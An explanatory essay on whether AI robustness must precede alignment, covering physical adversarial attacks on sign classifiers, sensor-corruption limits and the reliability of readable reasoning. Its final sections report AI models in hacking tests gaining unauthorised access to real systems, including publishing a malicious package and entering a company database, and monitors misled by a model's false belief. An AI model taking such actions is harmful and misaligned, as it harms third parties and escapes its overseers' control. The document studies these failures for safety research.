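# Does AI alignment depend on robustness first? The case for and against

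## The claim that robustness comes first, and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are unusual, corrupted or chosen to mislead it. Some researchers argue that robustness has to come first, because nobody can depend on any other alignment method while people can still fool AI systems about what is in front of them. Others treat robustness as one problem among several and expect progress on alignment without it. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "robust", "aligned" and "first" mean.

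Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stop sign that someone has put a few black and white stickers on. The car's vision system labels the sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and the car drives through the junction. Afterwards, an engineer reads the log of the reasoning the car's software wrote before it acted. According to the log, the sign permits 45, the lane is clear, and the car is below the limit, so it should hold its speed. The engineer will find no bad logic or bad aim in this reasoning, because the vision system had already misread the sign when the reasoning began.

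The case is a composite of real research. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers that could pass for graffiti on a real stop sign. Their classifier, a program that sorts images of road signs into types, identified it as a Speed Limit 45 sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving vehicle. The classifier did not steer a car or give reasons for its answers. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes several newer driving models that write out an analysis of the scene, or a one-sentence chain of causes, while planning a path.

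A model that explains its driving can also give a fluent but false account of the road when no one is attacking it. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and brightness changes to the camera images of one such model, Alpamayo R1. In one example, the model stopped tracking the vehicle ahead, and its explanation changed from keeping a distance to continuing in lane because nothing needed attention. The wording was as confident as on clean images. They conclude that transparent reasoning has little practical use without robustness to a degraded sensor, although they also found that when the explanation changed, the path often changed too. In a more extreme case, reported in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), vision-language models, which process images and text together, often gave confident driving recommendations with no image at all.

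### The claim in its original wording

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay subtitled *Why AI Robustness is a Necessary Condition for AI Alignment*, also uses the stop sign as an example. The hammer is a human attacker with limited means, such as stickers on a sign or voice commands at a pitch people cannot hear. The nuke is a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. It would turn its own power of optimisation on the machinery meant to guide it. The essay opens with the question of how anyone could build an AGI that won't outsmart humanity if nobody can build a narrow AI that a clever human can't trick.

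The essay makes its claim about other methods later, in reply to the objection that interpretability could solve alignment without robustness, since an AGI could simply explain its reasoning. It answers that an AGI would be too complex for people to follow, so its explanations would be a fragile basis for trust. It gives more weight to a second answer, that "even a perfectly 'interpretable' agent is useless if its underlying perceptions are flawed." An agent whose senses are deceived reasons from a false reality, however clear its reasoning is. The essay therefore calls robustness "a prerequisite for any other alignment technique to be reliable."

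This wording covers *any* other technique, although the argument for it deals only with interpretability. It also presents robustness as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that a method cannot work without it but may still fail with it. For example, a car that reads every sign correctly may recognise a stop sign and still drive through it if its designers rewarded it only for arriving early.

The intuition is older than the essay, which credits several predecessors, including Paul Christiano's 2018 post on techniques for improving worst-case performance. The essay adds a mathematical treatment of an AI system's tampering with its own reward as a robustness problem. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, had taken a related position in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which argues that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to attack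 and that this causes serious trouble for existing alignment proposals, including those that use one model to train or check another. In *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a list of reasons for concern from January 2024, Fabian Schimpf added that it might not matter whether advanced systems share human values if people can still make them misbehave badly.

### What has to be aligned, and by what means

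In this argument, "perception" covers everything a system receives about its situation, including images, text, tool results and what people tell it. An office assistant that acts on a forged email is in the same position as the car. A "deceived input" is any input that gives a system a false picture of its situation, whether the cause is deliberate deception or something like fog.

Alignment is the hardest of these terms to define. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that the literature contains many definitions, some of which conflict. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend. But scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much current work aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A narrower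 notion, intent alignment, requires only that a system try to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, whether or not it succeeds. The car at the junction did not behave as intended, but it may have been intent-aligned, since as far as anyone can tell from the log it was trying to obey the signs.

Interpretability is the set of methods for finding out why a model does what it does. The engineer in the example read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Other methods search the numbers the model computes for features, which are patterns that a person can name, such as one that appears whenever a stop sign is in view. These methods inspect a system but do not by themselves give it a goal.

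To do that, developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to earn more. The reward is hard to define because nobody has a formula for "helpful" or "drives considerately". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the approach that all the leading laboratories use, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs for helpfulness and their ratings replace the missing formula. Since people cannot rate every output, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on their ratings and use it to score the main model's behaviour during training. Training a reward model is an instance of value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or ratings instead of writing it down as a rule. A reward model is also a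 helper model, which is any model that people use to train or check the main one, such as an automated auditor that reads the main model's logs. Helper models matter here because somebody can try to falsify their inputs too.

Let f be a classifier, x an input and y its correct label. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that is close to x on some chosen measure of distance and for which f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong answer y* beforehand and looks for an x′ with f(x′) = y*. Eykholt and colleagues used a targeted attack on road signs. They began by searching for the smallest change to a single image that would produce the answer they wanted. A moving camera sees a sign from many distances and angles, so they then looked for one pattern that would work across a collection of photographs and simulated variations. They used a mask to confine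 the pattern to patches that resemble graffiti, and added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The resulting stickers are plainly visible, but people overlook them because they expect to see graffiti on road signs.

### Robust in what respect, against what, and how far

Calling a system "robust" leaves out most of what one needs to know. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) start from the intuitive definition, that small changes in input cause small changes in output, and ask what counts as small, which output, which changes, and how stable the output has to be. With each answer, the definition fits fewer systems. They end up with two questions, robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*, and a threshold of tolerable error that depends on the stakes. Protection against attackers is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist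 forecasting the spread of a virus. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) adds that robustness is relative and continuous, so a system can only be more or less robust than some alternative.

Tests on production cars show why it matters whether robustness refers to a whole system or one of its components. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used published sticker attacks to try to hide stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour signs from four vehicle models, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The attacks' success rates in the original papers averaged about 52%. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, 28 had no effect, though against certain functions an attack succeeded every time. One likely reason for the low overall rate is that commercial systems store each recognised sign and its location until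 the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments hides the sign throughout only about 35% of the time. But storing signs makes fake ones more effective, since a fake that fools the detector just 10% of the time at each of those ten moments will get into the car's memory about 65% of the time. The car as a whole is therefore more robust than its classifier against attacks that hide signs and less robust against fake signs.

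The first distinction in "against what" is between accident and malice. Natural robustness concerns conditions that arise by themselves, such as fog, worn paint or a situation missing from the training data. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give examples of stop signs that a driver should ignore, including signs on open gates, signs on shirts, and a sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody has designed to cause a mistake. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker may be able to trigger every time a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times. They also warn against treating the two as one test. Alignment training that attackers easily get around can still reduce accidental harm,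 so failing against attackers does not make it worthless.

The same contrast changes what "how far" means. Average-case robustness is how often a system behaves correctly over the range of conditions it is likely to meet. Worst-case robustness is how it behaves on the most damaging input within some permitted set. A sign reader that makes one error in a million has excellent average-case robustness, but very poor worst-case robustness if an attacker can find and reproduce that error. Researchers usually estimate the worst case by attacking the system themselves, which gives them only the worst input they found. Schimpf points out in *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* that failing to find adversarial examples does not mean there are none, since people have bypassed language models' safeguards with patterns that no automated search had discovered.

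Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) defines it as a guarantee of stable classification for any input within a certain range. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, where ε is a number the certifier has to state. This is the strongest of the three, but it has limits. A certificate for slight changes in the brightness of each pixel does not cover a sticker across a tenth of the sign. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, so a program that answers "speed limit" to every picture would earn a perfect certificate.

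### Three meanings of "necessary precondition"

Under these definitions, the claim that robustness is a precondition for alignment covers at least three separate claims. *The Hammer and the Nuke* switches between them without noting the change.

On the logical reading, no system can be aligned unless it is robust. Whether that is true depends almost entirely on the definition of alignment. Casper and Mindermann's working definition of alignment is AI that behaves as intended, and they describe robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances. On these definitions, robustness is alignment across more circumstances, so the claim is true but not very informative. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* explicitly makes robustness part of alignment, which it describes as being about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. If alignment means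 intent alignment, however, the car with the stickered sign is a counterexample, because its aims are aligned even though it misreads the sign.

Intent alignment still depends partly on robustness, though, because some inputs change what a system is trying to do as well as what it believes. For example, a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to drop its safeguards, can make the model work for an attacker even if the model understands its situation accurately. A lack of robustness to this kind of attack is therefore also a failure of intent alignment.

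On the operational reading, nobody can trust a method's results unless the system it works on is robust. The essay's sentence about a prerequisite for other techniques "to be reliable" fits this reading, which seems to be the most interesting version of the claim because it is neither true by definition nor obviously false. The engineer with the log may fairly conclude that the car reasons well from its reading of the signs, but also needs to know how often it misreads them before concluding that it is safe at junctions. How much robustness the second conclusion requires, in which component and against whom, depends on the method and its intended use.

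On the sequencing reading, research on robustness should come before research on other methods. The essay ends with something close to this, "a call for a redirection of effort". Several of its reasons have little to do with deceived perception. Work on robustness teaches researchers to think like attackers and produces tools such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). It also allows concrete tests today, whereas there is no AGI on which to test theories about AGI. These might be good reasons for more robustness research even if the operational reading were false.

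The operational reading can also hold while the sequencing reading fails. A clinic cannot trust its blood tests if its refrigerator lets the samples spoil, but that doesn't mean chemists developing a new test should wait for a better refrigerator. They can work with fresh samples whose condition they know. They may develop a test that tolerates some warming, or one that gives an odd reading when a sample has spoiled, which would show that the refrigerator is faulty. And if manufacturers are already improving refrigerators for everyone else, one more chemist on that job may add very little.

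Researchers can do some alignment work before robustness is solved. They can develop an interpretability tool in a controlled setting where they choose every input and know what it is. They can also work on fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods designed to work even though some of their components can be fooled. The claim that we cannot trust the results without robustness does not by itself show that robustness should come first. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that robustness will take longer than the other work, that the other work will mislead people in the meantime, or that nobody else will work on robustness. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* addresses the last premise, arguing that the safety community has often assumed the problem would solve itself. If that assumption is wrong, the case for moving effort to robustness is stronger,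 but this is a judgement about the state of research that no argument about perception can settle.

### A foundation, or one problem on a list

*The Hammer and the Nuke* treats robustness as something other methods depend on. Qi and colleagues distinguish security, which protects a system from attackers, from safety, which protects the world from the system. They claim, more cautiously, that security can "oftentimes" be a precondition of safety. Harm can follow when an attacker breaks a critical property of a system, but it doesn't have to.

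The influential alternative is the 2021 classification by Hendrycks and colleagues, which divides machine learning safety into four problems. Robustness means withstanding hazards, both rare events and adversaries. Monitoring means identifying hazards, which includes spotting anomalies, getting honest outputs from models and finding functions that somebody has hidden inside them. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. External safety covers risks in how people handle the systems, such as cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues presented all four as ready for research and did not treat robustness as a prerequisite for progress on alignment. Casper and Mindermann follow the same pattern in 2026, listing adversarial robustness as one of seven topics under designing and building a system and placing interpretability under checking the result.

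Problems that are listed separately can still depend on each other. When Hendrycks and colleagues explain why adversarial robustness matters, one of their examples is a neural network used to detect intruders or malware. The system fails if adversaries can change their behaviour enough to evade the network. Under the paper's own classification, this is a robustness failure, and it disables a monitoring method.

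## Whether reasoning is only as reliable as perception

The case for robustness first relies on the premise that an agent's reasoning can be no more reliable than its perception. *The Hammer and the Nuke* supports this premise on the grounds that reasoning from false inputs tends to go wrong. That is true, but it doesn't establish the premise, because an agent with one bad sense may have other evidence to reason from.

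### Conditional reliability

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this idea a precise form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the process that produced it. A process is reliable if it produces mostly true beliefs, as good eyesight does and wishful thinking does not. By this standard, an excellent reasoner with bad information would count as unreliable, because reasoning "cannot be expected to produce true belief" from false premises. Goldman therefore required reasoning to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs must be true when its inputs are true. Perception does not start from earlier beliefs, so it has to be reliable without that condition.

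Let p be the probability that an agent's perceptions are true, and r the probability that it reaches a true conclusion when they are. Let f be the probability that it reaches a true conclusion when they are false. Its overall chance of being right is then

r × p + f × (1 − p).

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.99, the agent is right between 89.1% and 99.1% of the time. It can be right more than 90% of the time because a false premise can lead to a true conclusion by luck. For example, a car that misreads a 35 mph limit as 45 will still be right that it is within the limit if it is stuck behind a lorry doing 30. So the accuracy of perception is not a strict upper bound on the agent's accuracy even here, though an attacker who chooses the false perception will choose one that makes f close to zero.

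Accurate perception does not guarantee accurate conclusions. Goldman noted that a series of fairly reliable processes may be extremely unreliable as a whole. If each step in a 20-step chain of reasoning has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 36%.

Goldman also described a weaker kind of justification, "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism", which requires only the last phase of a person's reasoning to be sound. Someone could meet this standard by reasoning impeccably from unjustified beliefs. Goldman allowed that we are tempted to call the conclusion justified, but denied that this is enough for knowledge, which requires every earlier step to be sound too. The engineer who read the car's log from the junction found sound reasoning from an unjustified starting point.

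Goldman's account has a further condition that counts against the premise. Suppose Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are fabrications. He ignores them and keeps believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman thought these beliefs were unjustified because Jones had evidence against them and did not use it. He concluded that justification depends on the processes a person could and should have used, as well as on the one that produced the belief. He required people to consider the evidence they already had, but not to gather more. By this standard, a car reasons badly if it relies on its camera without checking its map, which shows a stop sign at the junction, so the fault is partly in its reasoning and not only in its camera.

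The reliability of perception also depends on the environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* retells an example that Goldman used in 1976. Henry is driving through countryside full of barn façades that look real from the road, and he happens to point at the only real barn. His eyesight is normal and his belief that it is a barn is true, but he could easily have pointed at a façade and been wrong. Similarly, a camera that reads 98% of signs correctly on ordinary roads may do far worse where someone has put stickers on the signs. Goldman considered judging belief-forming processes only by how well they work in environments that nobody manipulates. That might be a fair rule for deciding whether to blame someone for a false belief, but it doesn't help a passenger whose car misreads an altered sign.

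Goldman's definition applies to beliefs, and a camera's label is arguably not a belief. *Dependent reliability* (2022) argues for revising the definition, partly to cover processes whose inputs are not all beliefs. For machines, a formal model avoids the question of whether the inputs are beliefs.

### An agent that acts on a false state

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

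Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary sees the true state s and shows the agent a state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually states close to s. The agent chooses its action as though ŝ were the true state, but the action takes effect in s, which the adversary cannot change. In their illustration, a car plans a route from a slightly wrong GPS position. The route would be safe from that position, but from the car's real position it leads into a wall.

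They proved a limit on how much such an adversary can cost the agent. Write Ṽ(s) for the agent's value when it faces the worst possible adversary. Then, for every state s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α × D, where α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R.

R is the largest reward or penalty available in a single step. D measures how far the adversary can shift the agent's behaviour. It is the largest difference, across all states, between the policy's action probabilities in the true state and those in any state the adversary could show instead. The difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

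With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, α is 182, so an agent whose action probabilities never shift by more than 0.01 can lose at most 1.82. Total reward here always lies between −10 and 10, so no agent can lose more than 20, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.11. With γ = 0.99, it is informative only if D is below about 0.01. The bound is therefore a useful guarantee for very steady policies but almost uninformative for others, especially those that plan far ahead.

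The bound depends on how much a false observation changes the agent's actions, not on how accurate its observations are. A car that stops at every junction has D = 0 whatever stickers are on the signs, so it loses nothing to the attacker, though it is slow even without an attack. Better perception can make D small if it lets the agent recognise s when it observes ŝ. Zhang and colleagues instead reduced D by penalising policies during training if their actions changed too much between neighbouring states.

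They also built a three-state example in which the adversary shows the agent the wrong state every time. The policy that is best without an adversary then earns nothing, while a random policy earns some reward. *The Hammer and the Nuke* applies the same model to the stop sign and describes the car as "acting optimally on flawed input". That is true only if "optimally" means optimally for an agent that assumes its input is accurate. The best policy can be quite different for an agent that knows somebody may be falsifying its input.

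### What a single observation can carry

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives the premise its strongest form. Let W be the state of the world, O the agent's observation and A its action, and suppose that A depends on W only through O. Then

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; O),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. No processing of O can add information about the world that O did not already carry.

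Suppose a sign is equally likely to be a stop sign or a speed limit sign, which is one bit of uncertainty. A camera that is right 98% of the time provides about 0.86 bits of information about the sign. If an attacker forces the camera to report a speed limit whatever the sign, the report never varies, so it provides no information. The car's action then can't depend on the real sign, and the same is true of any agent, even a superintelligent one.

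However, the inequality limits information, which is different from truth. A camera that always swaps the two signs is wrong every time but still carries the full bit of information. An agent that has worked out the swap can read every sign correctly by reversing the label. Reasoning can therefore be more accurate than the perceptions it starts from if the agent knows something about how they go wrong.

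An agent can also succeed at some tasks with very little information. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, found this when they tried to attack an agent playing the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Under the game's default settings, the agent found a fixed sequence of moves that was optimal whatever it saw, so false observations could not hurt it. The researchers had to make the starting position uncertain before an attack could do any harm.

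The most important qualification is that this argument assumes A depends on W *only* through O. Most agents also have other evidence, M, such as a map or their own earlier observations. The limit on the agent's information is then I(W; O, M), the information in O and M together, which is never less than the information in M alone. If the agent reasons correctly about how each source might fail, adding a corrupted source cannot leave it worse informed. But an agent that trusts the corrupted source too much can easily do worse than one without it.

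### Memory

An agent can sometimes recover the truth from observations that are all false. Suppose a robot moves along a line of numbered squares, and an adversary can shift each report of its position by at most one square. The robot gets the report "5", so it must be on 4, 5 or 6. It moves one square to the right, so it must now be on 5, 6 or 7. The next report is "8", so it must be on 7, 8 or 9. Only 7 fits both reports, so the robot knows where it is, although both reports were wrong.

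A more careful adversary would shift every report the same way. If the second report had been "6", the robot would still have had three squares to choose from. Memory lets the robot detect inconsistent lies because it knows three things the adversary cannot alter: its own move, how moves change its position, and the maximum size of a lie.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) puts this in terms of probabilities. An altered observation still carries partial information because the true state must be near the reported one, so the agent can assign a probability to each possible state and act on those probabilities. In a follow-up to the original model, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) also found that agents with memory can be more robust. They separated two weaknesses.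 An adversary may fool the neural network that picks out features of the scene, or the policy itself may be fragile even when it has perfect features. They showed the second in a small grid world where the policy was a simple table, so there was no network to fool and a better image classifier would not have helped. An adversary that reported neighbouring squares instead of the agent's true one still repeatedly drove the agent into traps, but a policy that used the history of observations was robust to the same adversary.

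In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) measured how much memory contributes. Like the robot on the line, their agent keeps the set of positions consistent with everything it has seen and done, and picks the action with the best worst case over that set. They compared it with a standard agent, which treats each report as true, and with an equally cautious agent that considers every position near the latest report but has no memory. The task was to reach a goal on a continuous map while avoiding bombs. The table gives average scores over ten training runs. The "tailored attacker" searched for the false report that would do the most damage, given how the particular agent chooses actions.

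| Agent | No attacker | Random noise | Tailored attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes each report | 4.1 | 4.3 | −20.8 |
| Cautious, no memory | −0.6 | 0.3 | −26.0 |
| Cautious, with memory | 3.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The standard agent coped well with random errors as large as the attacker's, so a test with noise alone would have made it look robust. Caution helped only when the agent also had memory, and with both it kept most of its performance under attack. Venkatesh and colleagues also trained an agent under attack but let it treat its reports as true afterwards, and it scored −16.1, not much better than the standard agent. Most of the protection therefore came from how the agent used its evidence when it acted.

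These results depend on favourable conditions. The agent had an exact model of how its moves changed its position and knew the maximum size of the lies. On a simpler map, a five-by-five grid where a lie could shift a report by a whole square instead of a quarter of one, the cautious agent with memory did far worse than the agent that believed its reports when nobody was attacking. It scored about −687, compared with about 7, mostly because it acted indecisively until the 1,000-step limit in 70% of episodes. Honest reports left it with an average of 3.6 possible squares, compared with 2.5 under attack. This fits the example of the line, where consistent reports, true or false, do not narrow down the possible positions.

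Adversaries can have memory too. In the version of Freeway with an uncertain start, Kaplowitz and colleagues computed a value of 0.857 for an agent with no adversary. Against an adversary, the value was 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about three-fifths of the loss. But they also constructed a short game where giving both sides memory reduces the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the adversary can base its lies on what the agent did earlier. Giving memory only to the agent could not have hurt it, since it could ignore what it remembered.

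### A map and a camera

When a deceiver controls every observation from one source, a second source can help more than memory can. Suppose a car is approaching a junction, and its map gives a 95% chance of a stop sign there and a 5% chance of a speed limit sign. The camera, which is right 98% of the time for either sign, reports a speed limit sign.

Taken at face value, the report is decisive. The camera would report a speed limit 2% of the time at a stop sign and 98% of the time at a speed limit, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a stop sign is

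(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

Now suppose the car allows a 10% chance that someone has forced the camera to report a speed limit whatever the sign. At a stop sign, the camera would then give this report with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. At a speed limit, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.982. The calculation becomes

(0.95 × 0.118) / (0.95 × 0.118 + 0.05 × 0.982) ≈ 0.70.

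A car that acts on the more likely sign drives on in the first case and brakes in the second. The camera and the map are the same in both cases, and the car brakes in the second only because it has considered the possibility of deception. But running a stop sign is far worse than stopping for no reason, and if it is more than about 2.6 times as bad, the car should brake even when the probability of a stop sign is only 28%.

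Suspicion makes the car less accurate when nobody attacks. If the car acts on the more likely sign, the second calculation makes it brake whatever the camera reports, so it is right 95% of the time, as often as the map. Believing the camera would make it right 98% of the time if nobody ever attacked, but only about 89% of the time if attackers controlled the camera at 10% of junctions. The two approaches are equally accurate at an attack rate of about 3.2%. An agent therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often people will try to deceive it. A car that puts the chance at one in a thousand will still calculate only a 29% chance of a stop sign.

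The car also needs to recognise when two pieces of evidence are not independent. Suppose the camera takes a second picture and again reports a speed limit. If the car treats this as independent evidence, the probability of a stop sign falls below 1%. But a sticker that fooled the camera once will probably fool it again. If the car assumes that an attacker who controls one picture controls both, the probability falls only from 70% to 66%. The map is useful because whoever put the stickers on the sign did not edit the map. If the same person could also edit the map, the 95% would be no more reliable than the camera's report.

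### How many sensors can be false

Control engineers know exactly how much corruption a system with several sensors can tolerate, at least under idealised conditions. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) examines when an operator can still work out the exact true state of a system, such as a power grid, after an attacker takes over some of its sensors and can make them report anything.

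For example, if one of three thermometers in a room gives a false reading, however far off, the operator can ignore it because the other two agree. But if an attacker sets two of them to the same false temperature, the accurate one looks faulty. With only two thermometers, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which thermometer to trust. The car with a map and a camera had the same problem, and it could choose between them only because it had probabilities for how each might fail.

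The general model has a state x with n components, which changes at each step by a known linear rule, x(t+1) = A x(t). There are p sensors with readings y(t) = C x(t) + e(t), where the matrix C describes what the sensors measure and e(t) is whatever the attacker adds. The model has no ordinary noise, so e is zero for sensors the attacker doesn't control. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, and the operator does not know which they are. The system can tolerate false readings from any q sensors only if, for any two different starting states, more than 2q sensors would at some point give different true readings. If only 2q or fewer would differ, the attacker could falsify up to q of them so that the readings fit either state with no more than q false sensors.

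An operator can therefore never be sure of recovering the state if half or more of the sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems of this kind reach this limit, so the operator can tolerate two false sensors out of five, or 17 out of 35. "Almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen matrices will reach the limit with probability 1, but nobody chooses the matrices of a real system at random. Their own model of a power grid has 35 sensors, and the state can't be recovered without one of them, which measures the rotor angle of a generator. Recovery therefore can't be guaranteed if an attacker can falsify even one sensor of their choice, although the general result might suggest that the grid could tolerate 17 false ones.

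The results were much better when they assumed that this sensor was safe. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings is too slow for large systems, so they used a faster approximation. In 200 simulations for each number of attacked sensors, the approximation always recovered the state with up to four false sensors, and did so more than 90% of the time with up to 12. But the false readings in these simulations were random, and a clever attacker might do more damage with the same number of sensors.

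They also proved a result about control that supports the original premise. Suppose a rule for controlling the system brings it to its target faster than any part of it would settle by itself, despite false readings from any q sensors. Then the operator could have recovered the true state from those readings. No controller, however ingenious, can control the system this well without good enough evidence. The result fails without the speed condition, and they gave a counterexample. If every component of the state halves at each step by itself, and each is measured by only one sensor, a single false sensor is enough to hide the true state. But the system will settle at zero even if every sensor is false and the controller does nothing.

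### What the premise comes to

The proofs about sensors rely on an argument that applies to any agent. If a deceiver can make two situations look identical through every source of information the agent has, including its memory, the agent will behave the same way in both. The deception may do little harm if one action is acceptable in both situations, such as stopping at a junction. But if the situations call for different actions, the agent will fail in at least one, however well it reasons.

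An agent's reasoning is limited by all its evidence together, which is a weaker premise than that reasoning is only as reliable as perception. One unreliable sense need not make the agent's reasoning much less reliable. But if something is trying to deceive the agent, the agent needs something the deceiver does not control, whether a map, enough uncompromised sensors, or a limit on how far false readings can be from the truth. It must also know roughly how its sources can fail, and it has to get that knowledge from some source too.

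For an agent to reason well, its evidence as a whole and its way of combining that evidence must be robust. The premise therefore does not show that every classifier must be. Robustness is hard to judge from the number of sources, because they may not be independent. If an office assistant checks a suspicious email against the calendar and the shared notes, but all three belong to an account that an attacker has taken over, the assistant effectively has one source rather than three.

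## Readable reasoning that starts from false inputs

An agent with false evidence will often reason its way to a bad action, but people may be able to read the reasoning and see where it went wrong. *The Hammer and the Nuke* thinks this is little help. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent chooses its actions by reasoning from its picture of the world.
2. An attacker or an accident can make that picture false.
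3. Sound reasoning from a false picture can lead to a harmful action.
4. Making the reasoning readable does not make the picture true.
5. Therefore, interpretability is useless, or at least unreliable, unless the agent's perception is robust.

The premises are mostly right. The first has exceptions, such as the Freeway agent that played well without looking, but it holds for most agents that matter here. The car at the junction illustrates the second and third. The fourth is hard to deny, since a log records only what the car's software treated as true.

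The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about the agent and the conclusion is about the people reading its reasoning. Those people may know things the agent doesn't. The engineer reads in the log that the sign permits 45 mph, looks at a photograph of the junction, and sees a stop sign with stickers on it. Without the log, the engineer would know only that the car failed to stop, which could also happen if its brakes had failed or if it was optimizing only for arriving early. Readable reasoning may even be most useful when the inputs are false, because it puts the false premise in writing.

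The claim that readable reasoning is unreliable here is easier to defend than the claim that it is useless. To prevent the harm, a reader must have evidence that the agent lacks or ignores, read the reasoning in time, and find in it the premise the agent is really acting on. If each condition holds independently 90% of the time, the reader will catch about 73% of cases. That is much better than nothing but poor protection against an attacker, who will look for cases in the other 27%. The reader's own source of information has to be robust for this to work, even if the agent's perception is not.

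### When the reader believes the same thing

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents that year in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened during tests of hacking ability, built by an outside company, in which each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional organisation's machine. The prompts presented the task as an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Both the models and their human overseers were wrong about this, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. One incident consisted of four runs of the same test, so there were seven runs in total, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

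If a staff member had checked one of these runs and read that the model was exploring a "simulated internet", the phrase would not have alarmed them, because staff also thought the tests were cut off from the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents only after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth later in transcripts the scan had missed.

An automated monitor can also pick up a false belief from the reasoning it is supposed to check. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because they concluded from its reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic also tested the classifiers it attaches to a released model, Claude Fable 5, to block hacking. These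 would have stopped all three incidents it examined in depth. A filter that blocks hacking of any kind depends less on correctly judging whether the target is real.

### When the reader arrives too late

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but by then 15 outside machines had installed it, and the model had used what it obtained from one of them to enter a real company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The incident Anthropic found last happened in January 2026, and nobody noticed it until August.

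Detection was also delayed in a separate case. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, this went on between 25 and 28 July. The institute's security team then noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within about an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the recent incidents at several organisations had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

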